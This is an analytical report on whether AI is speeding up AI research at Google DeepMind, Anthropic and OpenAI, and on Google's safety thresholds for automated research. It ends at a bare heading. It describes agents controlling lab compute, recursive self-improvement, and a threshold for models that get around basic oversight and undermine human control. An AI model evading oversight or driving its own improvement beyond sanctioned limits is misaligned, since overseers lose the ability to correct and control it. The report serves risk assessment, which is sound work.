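If people's work were the only limit on research speed, most of the gain would come as AI took over the last few percent of the work. If AI did its share instantly, research would be twice as fast with AI doing half of the work, 10 times as fast with AI doing 90%, and 100 times as fast with AI doing 99%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar idea in an economic model, in which better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents an intelligence explosion.

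That omission matters because experiments take time to run even when AI does all the human steps. If experiments take up 40 of a project's 100 days and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so research is only 2.5 times as fast.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether AI could cause an explosion in research depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are complements, replacing every researcher with AI speeds up research only to the limit set by its compute. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers could have started the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion could happen with the chips a laboratory already has, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

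Genewein and colleagues don't commit to a view on whether human-level AI would speed up AI research. They find it plausible that it would, until it met some other limit, such as a rapidly growing need for resources. Better chips would also take time to manufacture, however quickly AI designed them. Self-improvement could instead stall early for lack of good feedback. A laboratory can't keep improving its models unless it can tell which version is better, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for general abilities beyond the human level.

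## What did Sergey Brin claim, and does it contradict the report?

Brin claimed that Gemini models had begun to help build their successors and that AI development inside Google was accelerating. Google's safety report supports the first claim. The second is consistent with the report only if the acceleration was small or too recent to affect the models Google had scored. A disagreement that is harder to reconcile arose in late November, when Google DeepMind's head credited self-improvement with gains that Google had attributed to other causes in October.

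### The roundtable

Brin was fairly modest about Google's progress, saying it was starting to get onto what IT之家 translates as a treadmill of recursive self-improvement (RSI). 凤凰网 quotes him on researchers and models working together on the next version, but reports the acceleration in its own words. He may have said outright that development was speeding up, or a reporter may have condensed a longer and more careful answer.

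As evidence, Brin pointed to the Flash models that Google released before Gemini 4. Small models like these are a natural place to look for a fast loop because they take less time to train than large ones, so each can help with its successor after weeks instead of most of a year. Google had released four Flash models in 106 days.

Their scores don't show faster progress in ability, though, because in September Gemini 3.8 Flash was still on the old trend of the General Capability Index (GCI).

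Brin's argument is stronger as a claim about efficiency. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from the larger class. Google got more ability out of a smaller model, an efficiency gain that the GCI doesn't measure. But small models have been overtaking older large ones for years. To show acceleration, Google would need evidence that this now happens sooner, for example that a Flash model took twelve months to match the best large model in 2025 and only six in 2026.

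Brin also said that by the time people saw the launch video, Google would already be several models further on. This is plausible, since on 10 October, three days before Argon's general release, 新智元's *刚刚，谷歌下一代杀器Gemini 4 Carbon曝光！RSI大招逼近Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Google was testing its next model, Carbon, on an internal coding platform. But the number of unreleased models a company has depends on how long it tests them as well as how fast it builds them. A laboratory that finishes a model every month and tests each one for three months has three in testing at any time. If it extends testing to five months, it will eventually have five in testing without building any faster.

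### Argon use instead of chips

Vihan Jain, who leads the RSI work on Gemini, gave more specific evidence. He posted that post-training teams were asking for Argon use instead of chips. According to 凤凰网, he took this as a sign that RSI had sped up.

Teams usually ask for whatever helps them most. If they would rather have Argon than bare chips, that is good evidence of participation, because Argon is probably doing useful work for them.

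It is weaker evidence of speed, because Argon itself runs on chips. An allowance of Argon use is an allowance of computing with a model already loaded. Suppose a post-training project used to take 100 chip-days (one chip working for one day), all spent on training:

- If it now takes 40 chip-days of training and 60 of running Argon, the total is still 100. Argon uses most of the computing, but the project costs as much as before.
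- If it takes 40 chip-days of training and only 20 of running Argon, the total is 60. The same chips can complete 1.67 times as many projects.

Jain's remark is compatible with both. It also suggests that computing power is still scarce inside Google, since teams would not need allowances if they could all use Argon as much as they liked.

### Brin's push for self-improving models

Brin is an advocate for RSI at Google rather than a neutral observer. 凤凰网 reports that he has become more involved in Gemini, has used his influence as co-founder to move resources to the projects he considers most effective, and has pressed the company to give RSI more weight. He told an audience in June that he was "deep into self-improvement game", according to Search Engine Journal.

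Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit*, an opinion piece about Google's strategy, quotes two of Brin's memos. In the earlier one, he urged the Gemini team to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using Google's own AI, and called for 60-hour weeks. The later one was about a "strike team" for coding. Brin wanted to "turn our models into primary developers", and described the end goal as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself".

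As part of this push, Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, onto the coding team, and within months he left for Anthropic, according to Turing Post. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that DeepMind had previously pursued a wider range of research than its rivals under its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that both of Gemini's co-leads quit for a startup that same day.

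All of this could affect the speed of research without any help from AI. Putting more people and chips on Gemini should speed up progress, and losing senior researchers should slow it. Brin could have seen a real acceleration that came mostly from his own reorganization. He also has a stake in the result, since he argued for the strategy.

### Kavukcuoglu's two interviews

Kavukcuoglu discussed self-improvement twice in November, and he was more cautious the first time. On DeepMind's podcast, he said that agents now control part of the lab's compute. They decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the budget and carry out the work, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). This goes well beyond the coding and bug-fixing that Google described in October. However, Google has not said what share of the compute the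 agents control, and the significance of the change depends heavily on whether it is closer to 1% or 30%.

In the same podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that full RSI was still some way off. According to *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026), he also described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off. If so, agents can't simply repeat the steps that produced the last model, and people still have to work out much of the method each time.

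The *Financial Times* published its interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. In The News International's account, he called recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a major factor" in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* that he called it a significant factor in DeepMind's improved standing. 羅 (2026) uses weaker wording still in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, reporting only that he linked the gains to progress in RSI.

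Kavukcuoglu may not have used the term "recursive self-improvement" himself. Faisal notes that the interview does not quote him using it, so the phrase comes from the newspaper's summary. The interview also gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Some social media posts went much further, announcing that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. A fact-check compared eight such claims with the newspaper's text and found support for only three.

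Kavukcuoglu gave RSI only part of the credit. According to 羅, he also told the newspaper that Google stays competitive because it designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and puts its models into its own products. These advantages would help Google even if its models did no research.

### Four releases in five weeks

Kavukcuoglu also linked RSI to Google's faster launches. The four Gemini 4 models came out within 36 days, about three times the rate of the earlier Flash series.

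The four models are different products, not successive versions of one model, so research did not necessarily become three times as fast. 羅 describes Carbon as the model for difficult work that needs long reasoning and Hydrogen as the fast one for everyday tasks. Neon falls between them in ability and cost. Google may have based several of them on much of the same research.

Release dates also depend on when a company chooses to release its models. If a lab finishes models in March, May, July and September and releases them all in October, customers see four launches in a month, although each model took two months. Google was already testing Carbon before Argon came out, so it had at least one model in reserve.

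The gap between Google's major models grew during the period when AI took over most of the coding, if the 3.1 update is not counted. Gemini 3 Pro came out eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Argon came out almost eleven months after Gemini 3 Pro. Version numbers are partly a marketing choice, so this comparison is rough, but it is no rougher than counting four launches.

Google may also have removed obstacles that had little to do with AI. CTech reported that four sources blamed the company's bureaucracy for slow releases. Two sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. A new head and more chips could ease both problems. AI could still have helped, for instance by finding bugs in the last weeks before a launch.

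### Taking part, or speeding things up?

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears once participation in research is separated from acceleration.

| Speaker | Claim | Does it fit Google's October finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Brin | Researchers and models build the next version together | Yes |
| Brin | AI development at Google is accelerating | Only if the gain was small or recent |
| Brin | The Flash models are evidence of this | For efficiency or frequent releases, but not for ability |
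| Jain | Post-training teams ask for Argon use instead of chips | Yes |
| Kavukcuoglu, podcast | Agents run some experiments, but full RSI is still some way off | Yes |
| Kavukcuoglu, *Financial Times* | RSI was a major factor in better models and faster releases | Depends on how much of the gain came from AI |

Brin's remark about researchers and models is close to Google's own finding of partial automation. Even his claim of acceleration can be consistent with the report, because Google ruled out only a "significant" acceleration. People at the lab might well notice a 20% speed-up that barely showed in the GCI, and Brin could correctly call that acceleration even if the safety team correctly called it insignificant.

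### Did they mean different models?

Google's October finding was based on models up to Argon, while Brin was already thinking about later ones. According to Faisal, the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Much of this help came too late to influence Argon's basic design, but it could have done more for the models that followed.

This explanation fits Kavukcuoglu's interview best. He spoke almost seven weeks after the safety report came out, and three of the four Gemini 4 models were newer than the one it covered. The explanation also fits Brin's remark about being several models ahead, but not his use of the Flash models, which were older than Argon and included one that Google had already scored as on trend.

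GCI scores for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon would not yet show whether research has sped up. Even if the pace of research had doubled when Argon came out, a model released a month later would score only 0.1 points higher than it would have at the normal pace. The difference in score between a fast, cheap model and a slow, thorough one could easily be larger.

### Safety report, launch video and newspaper

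The three occasions also required different kinds of answers. The safety team had to judge whether faster AI research posed a risk, so it had good reason to ask for strong evidence before declaring a significant speed-up. Brin spoke in a discussion accompanying a product launch, where enthusiasm is normal.

Kavukcuoglu spoke to the *Financial Times* at a difficult time for Alphabet's shares. The company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and worries about that spending had cut its market value by about half a trillion dollars in a single day in October, Faisal reports. The claim that AI improves itself helps to justify the expense. Kavukcuoglu also told the newspaper, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier."

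These pressures can explain why the speakers chose different words, but not whose description is accurate. The same explanation would work for almost any two statements by a large company. It also fits the podcast poorly, because Kavukcuoglu was promoting DeepMind there too and still said that full RSI was some way off.

### What made Argon better?

The accounts still conflict on what caused Argon's gains. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment, while Kavukcuoglu credited RSI with much of the improvement in the Gemini 4 family, which includes Argon.

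The two explanations may overlap. Brin's coding team was an organizational investment meant to get AI models to do more of the development. It would appear in the budget as extra staff and chips, even though agents would be doing more of the research. If Google counts such projects as organizational investment, that category already includes some of AI's contribution, so Google can't use it as an alternative explanation to AI.

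The seriousness of the disagreement depends on how much AI contributed. If AI made research 20% faster in the six months before Argon's release, it would have added 0.12 points, which is 40% of Argon's 0.3-point lead over the trend but only 13% of the total 0.9-point gain since April. In that case, an executive explaining why Argon did so well could fairly call AI a major factor, and a safety team could fairly report no significant acceleration.

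However, if AI produced the whole lead, research ran at 1.5 times its old speed for half a year, and Google's finding would be hard to defend. Knowing how much either AI or compute contributed would narrow the disagreement. If nine tenths of the lead came from compute, AI can account for little of it, but if only a tenth did, the finding depends on what Google meant by organizational investment.

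## Do other laboratories and outside evaluators see a speed-up?

Anthropic reports a clear speed-up. METR, an evaluation group that spent eleven weeks at the company, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Google found steady progress instead, although the low end of METR's range is close to the fastest improvement consistent with Google's scores. Evidence from outside the labs is mixed. By August 2026, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025, but public records for making algorithms more efficient showed no clear acceleration.

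### Code, staff estimates and tests at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, slightly more than Google's share in October. The figure had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

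In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed.

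Tests with a fixed goal avoid that problem. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up some code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models have become very good at this step, but a laboratory's real training code probably has much less waste to remove than the test code.

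Anthropic also tested Claude agents on a more open-ended problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

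In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. But Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and those decisions are easier to beat than researchers' decisions in general.

### The three laboratories side by side

OpenAI said in its post on GPT-5.6, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, that the model had launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text so that a large one only has to check it. The improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient, so the same output needs about 13% less computing. That helps research, because agents and reinforcement learning both generate a lot of text, but it doesn't measure the speed of research as a whole.

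| Laboratory | Date in 2026 | Figure or conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March | Researchers produce about 4 times as much with AI | Poll of 130 staff |
| Anthropic | May | AI writes more than 80% of merged code | Company code records |
| OpenAI | By August | Text generation more than 15% more efficient | Measurement of one component |
| Anthropic | August | Research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast | Internal indicators |
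| Anthropic | Late September | At least 1.5 times as fast | Estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card |
| Google DeepMind | October | AI writes more than 75% of production code | Company figure |
| Google DeepMind | October | No significant overall speed-up | Trend in the General Capability Index (GCI) |

Google and Anthropic have nearly the same share of AI-written code but reached different conclusions about speed. This is probably both because the share is a poor indicator of how fast research moves and because the two companies judge speed differently.

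### Anthropic's rising estimates

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

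A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of progress. But a laboratory moving at 1.9 times its old speed and one moving at 1.1 times can both truthfully report that they haven't doubled it. Google's phrase "no significant acceleration" also leaves the size of any speed-up unclear.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the model's effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". This does not rule out a speed-up, because the current trend may already be faster than the old one.

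The estimates then rose as newer models were added. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a rise from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and to about 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models. The unreleased models made it much less plausible that progress had been steady apart from one large jump with Mythos, which was a possible reading of the public models alone.

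### What METR concluded

METR's estimate concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported a broader claim, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers even its narrower estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

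On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes its best models harder to tell apart.

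METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.67 rather than 2. The same calculation gives 1.23 for METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.14 for its upper figure of 3.

Most of METR's evidence for these judgments is not public. METR disclosed that one team member had been offered a job at Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding of a substantial acceleration is more persuasive because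 its team did not expect one.

AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon could. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Twice the progress may take ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

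Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If methods normally supply two thirds of progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

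Researchers also need compute for experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, output grows with the square root of labour if compute is fixed. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

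The same arithmetic in reverse could explain how researchers at Google can be busy and satisfied while the trend stays flat. If AI doubled their effective labour, methods would improve 1.41 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.21 times as fast. After six months, that would add only about 0.13 points to the GCI.

If AI caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, a shortage of compute can't limit progress as much as some economists think. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, even unlimited labour would only double the rate at which methods improve. By Cotra's calculation, that rate would have to be 2.5 to three times as high to produce a doubling from software alone. Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, but still thinks compute could become a limit later. He also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming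 easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

### Vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms

If AI were speeding up discovery, records kept outside the laboratories might show it too. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to gather and analyze as many such records as it could find, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

The clearest change was in software security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times its 2025 rate. Disclosures for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, though only 1.3% carried a sign that AI had helped find them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10% in the first half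 of 2026, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%.

Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but METR found the change harder to measure. Submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects, almost doubled between January and July. More papers don't necessarily mean more important results, so METR also looked at established lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three of them in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, but METR considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

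METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimization, the kind of discovery closest to AI research.

| Series | What people try to improve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set quality | Regular progress since September 2025, with five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | AI cut the accepted record by about 23% |
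| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed copy of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of commercial optimization software | Four yearly gains of between 0.6% and 13.1% |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of optimization problems | Most activity in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year |
| Matrix multiplication | Theoretical limit on the number of steps | Very little change since 2010 |

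Some of these series could hardly have shown a change in 2026, because Gurobi's figures end with its 2025 release and new records for the Hutter Prize and matrix multiplication are rare. The two training contests are the most relevant, and AI contributed to both.

Those contributions were not large compared with what people had already achieved. Training time in the nanoGPT series has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or by roughly 60% a year on average. At that pace, a new record that cuts the time by 10% equals only about six weeks of normal progress. Progress did pick up in September 2025, after being slow from January to August, possibly because contestants used AI without saying so. In CIFAR-10, the company Hiverge set the latest accepted record with its AI system, but earlier improvements by people had been about as large.

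METR suggests several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, or AI may be better at that task. Some fields have better records. Laboratories may also keep algorithmic discoveries secret, and Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping outsiders develop frontier models. The public record could therefore be flat even if progress inside a laboratory is rapid.

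It may also be becoming outdated. In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because it performed strongly on a version of the nanoGPT contest. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Longer tasks and faster research

METR's second set of public measurements covers time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. The increase is nearly five doublings, which would take about 17 months at their estimated pace of one every 3.6 months.

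Measuring such long tasks is difficult. METR's measurement of Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, had already reached the upper end of what its old tasks could measure. To add a 27-hour task, METR needs someone with the right skills who can spend most of a working week on it, and preferably several people, since some will fail. When nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate how long the task would take.

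ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how these uncertainties affect the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the horizons are too long by the same factor, their growth rate stays the same. A bias that increases with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may recruit more skilled people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

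Judgment is harder to measure than coding because a person has to assess the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

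Longer horizons don't by themselves show that research is moving faster. They measure what a model can do when given a task, but a laboratory's speed also depends on how often staff delegate such tasks, how long they spend checking the results and whether chips are free for experiments.

Even as a measure of how fast models improve, the doubling time is evidence of acceleration only if it gets shorter. Anthropic says it fell from seven months to about four. But Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found in several measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, before Anthropic launched Claude Code. The further drop from about four months to 3.6 is hardly larger than the differences between the estimates from ErnestScribbler's methods.

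### When do researchers expect AI to take over?

OpenAI has given the most specific dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might miss them. The two goals are far apart, because an intern can be useful while someone else chooses the problems and checks the work.

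Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has estimated a roughly 60% chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028. The company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met when it released Mythos 5.2, a decision that Mowshowitz (2026) disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At Google, Kavukcuoglu said only that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) was still some way off.

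Most of the researchers in Gladstone AI's October 2026 report expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) within three to twelve months (January to October 2027). They came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so many had probably seen evidence that the public hasn't. Press coverage does not appear to explain how Gladstone chose them, which matters because researchers worried about RSI may be more willing to talk about it.

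Coverage also leaves unclear what they meant by RSI. If they meant an AI that can build its successor without people, they were much more confident than Clark, and they expected it well before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If they meant that AI would noticeably speed up work on the next model, METR's findings suggest that Anthropic had already reached that point. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which falls between these readings. Todd's extrapolation is that Claude would lead research at the company by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

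### How far apart are Google and Anthropic?

Google and METR agree that important parts of model development still need people, but they differ on whether AI's help has made the whole process much faster. The capability scores suggest that this difference is real.

Argon scored 3.3 on the GCI in October 2026. If Google's pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025, as Anthropic's apparently did, Argon would have scored about 4.1. The trend stood at about 1.8 in October 2025, so Argon's gain over the year was 1.5 points, 1.25 times the normal 1.2. That ratio is just below the 1.3 that METR would not have found surprising at Anthropic, and somewhat below the 1.4 it calculated with all developers' models. The ratio is also the most favorable figure for Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was still on the old trend a month earlier.

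Unreleased models could explain some of the gap. Including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9, and including any that Google's calculation leaves out might raise Google's figure too.

The baselines differ too. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period starting in March 2024, whereas Google's trend starts in late 2024, after the industry had sped up. Suppose a laboratory gained 8 points a year until October 2024 and 15 points a year since. Its current pace would be 1.2 times the average for METR's baseline period, but the same as the average since late 2024. This effect is too small to explain an estimate of 1.9, and according to nostalgebraist's analysis, Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024.

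Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than its rivals did, as nostalgebraist suggests. In that case, Google could have made much of the same gain before its trend began. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the gap comes from Anthropic making better use of AI.

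## What does the finding mean for safety rules on self-improving AI?

If Google's finding is right, Argon had not reached either threshold for automated AI research in the company's safety rules. One is a speed-up in AI progress, so Google has to measure the pace of its research to know whether it has reached that threshold. The finding is less useful to governments that may want to limit the pace of AI development, because they would need figures from every major developer on a shared scale.

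### Why a safety report measures research speed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains the company's rules for severe risks, treats automated AI research as a danger that makes other dangers worse. If AI capabilities grow faster than people can study them, society becomes less able to deal with criminals who misuse AI or with models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Someone who stole a model that speeds up AI research could also use it to build more powerful models.

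Besides testing a model's research skills, Google counts its own progress as evidence. This would be unwise for a danger such as cyberattacks, because attackers may work much harder than Google's testers to get harmful results from a model. But Google doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its own researchers haven't become much faster with Argon, other people with the same model probably haven't either.

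That reasoning assumes that effort matters more than how a laboratory organizes its work. But Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a laboratory's workflows, rather than from a model alone. A competitor with better workflows might get more speed out of an equally capable model, which may be one reason Anthropic appears to have sped up more than Google.

### The acceleration and automation thresholds

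Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). At a CCL, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, has two CCLs for machine-learning research and development (ML R&D):

- **ML R&D acceleration level 1:** the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.
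- **ML R&D automation level 1:** the model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

The framework gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical rates". Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling. The dates could matter as much as the number. If Google compared each year only with the one before, a pace that rose by 25% a year would always look like a modest change, even though it would almost double in three years. Google could avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline, such as the trend in its General Capability Index (GCI) since late 2024.

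A speed-up also counts towards the threshold only if AI caused it. Suppose Google's models began to improve twice as fast only because the company bought more chips. Safety teams would have half as much time to prepare for each gain in ability, but no model would have reached the acceleration level. Google's explanation for Argon's unusually high score therefore affects the safety verdict, since any part that came from extra compute doesn't count.

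Whether a model reaches the automation level depends on its cost as well as its ability. If a research team costs $5 million a year and a model can do all its work for $20 million, the model doesn't reach the level. It could do so later without becoming more capable, if the cost of running it fell by three quarters.

### What Google must do at a threshold

Google sets an alert threshold slightly before each CCL. When a model crosses it, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the company may simply move the alert threshold.

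Once a model reaches the CCL itself, Google must write a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and which colleagues or outsiders could assess. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google releases the model or uses it for high-risk work inside the company. Google lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk use. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft. On a scale from the research organization RAND, it recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for the automation threshold.

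None of this requires Google to slow down. The approval requirement doesn't cover further development, so the company could continue training a model that had reached either level. The governance body could refuse to let the model work on AI research, which would probably slow that research, but the decision would be Google's. The company can also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because competitors' similar models are no better protected.

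Google aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That commitment doesn't apply if Google decides its safeguards are sufficient. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes several of the April changes but criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgment with little external accountability.

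### Where Argon stands

Google's two findings correspond closely to the two thresholds. If AI research hasn't accelerated significantly, Argon can't have reached the acceleration level, and if people are still involved in the work, it can't have reached full automation.

The evidence that Google has not reached these levels is stronger for automation than for acceleration. Argon completed only about half of Google's internal research engineering tasks, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The acceleration level may be much closer. Google's scores are consistent with a speed-up of as much as 50% since April, and outsiders can't tell whether that would meet the level without a definition of "substantially".

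The safety report also assesses Argon against a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. The TCL for loss of control is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it can plan towards a goal well enough that it could discover and use details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. Google defines this as the point where, without further safeguards, it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally.

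The finding about research speed doesn't help determine whether Argon has reached the TCL, because a model could be skilled at avoiding oversight without making research any faster. Google assesses the TCL separately. Press coverage concentrated on research speed and does not appear to have reported the result of that assessment.

### Would the warning come early enough?

The acceleration level is reached only after research has sped up, so on its own it gives a late warning. Suppose AI doubled the speed of research in January and the effect took six months to reach finished models. By October, GCI scores would be only 0.3 points above the old trend, no more than Argon's lead. The gap would take until the following January to reach 0.6 points, which is much harder to explain away. If Google waited for that, its researchers would already have done in one year what used to take two. A thief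 could also have stolen the model during that year, before the framework required Google to consider stronger security.

Google addresses this with the alert threshold, which can be based on test results and expert judgment as well as the pace of progress. Tests can reveal a model's research skills before those skills affect the GCI. Google also says it may test more often when progress is fast, and may add safeguards before a model reaches a CCL.

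This should work if AI's contribution grows gradually. But the framework places the alert threshold only "marginally earlier" than the CCL and gives no figure for either. If research sped up suddenly once AI took over the last human step, a single new model could cross both at once. Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed an early warning line, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models. In September, leading AI researchers warned that society might not get a second chance to prepare (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

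### The employees' statement

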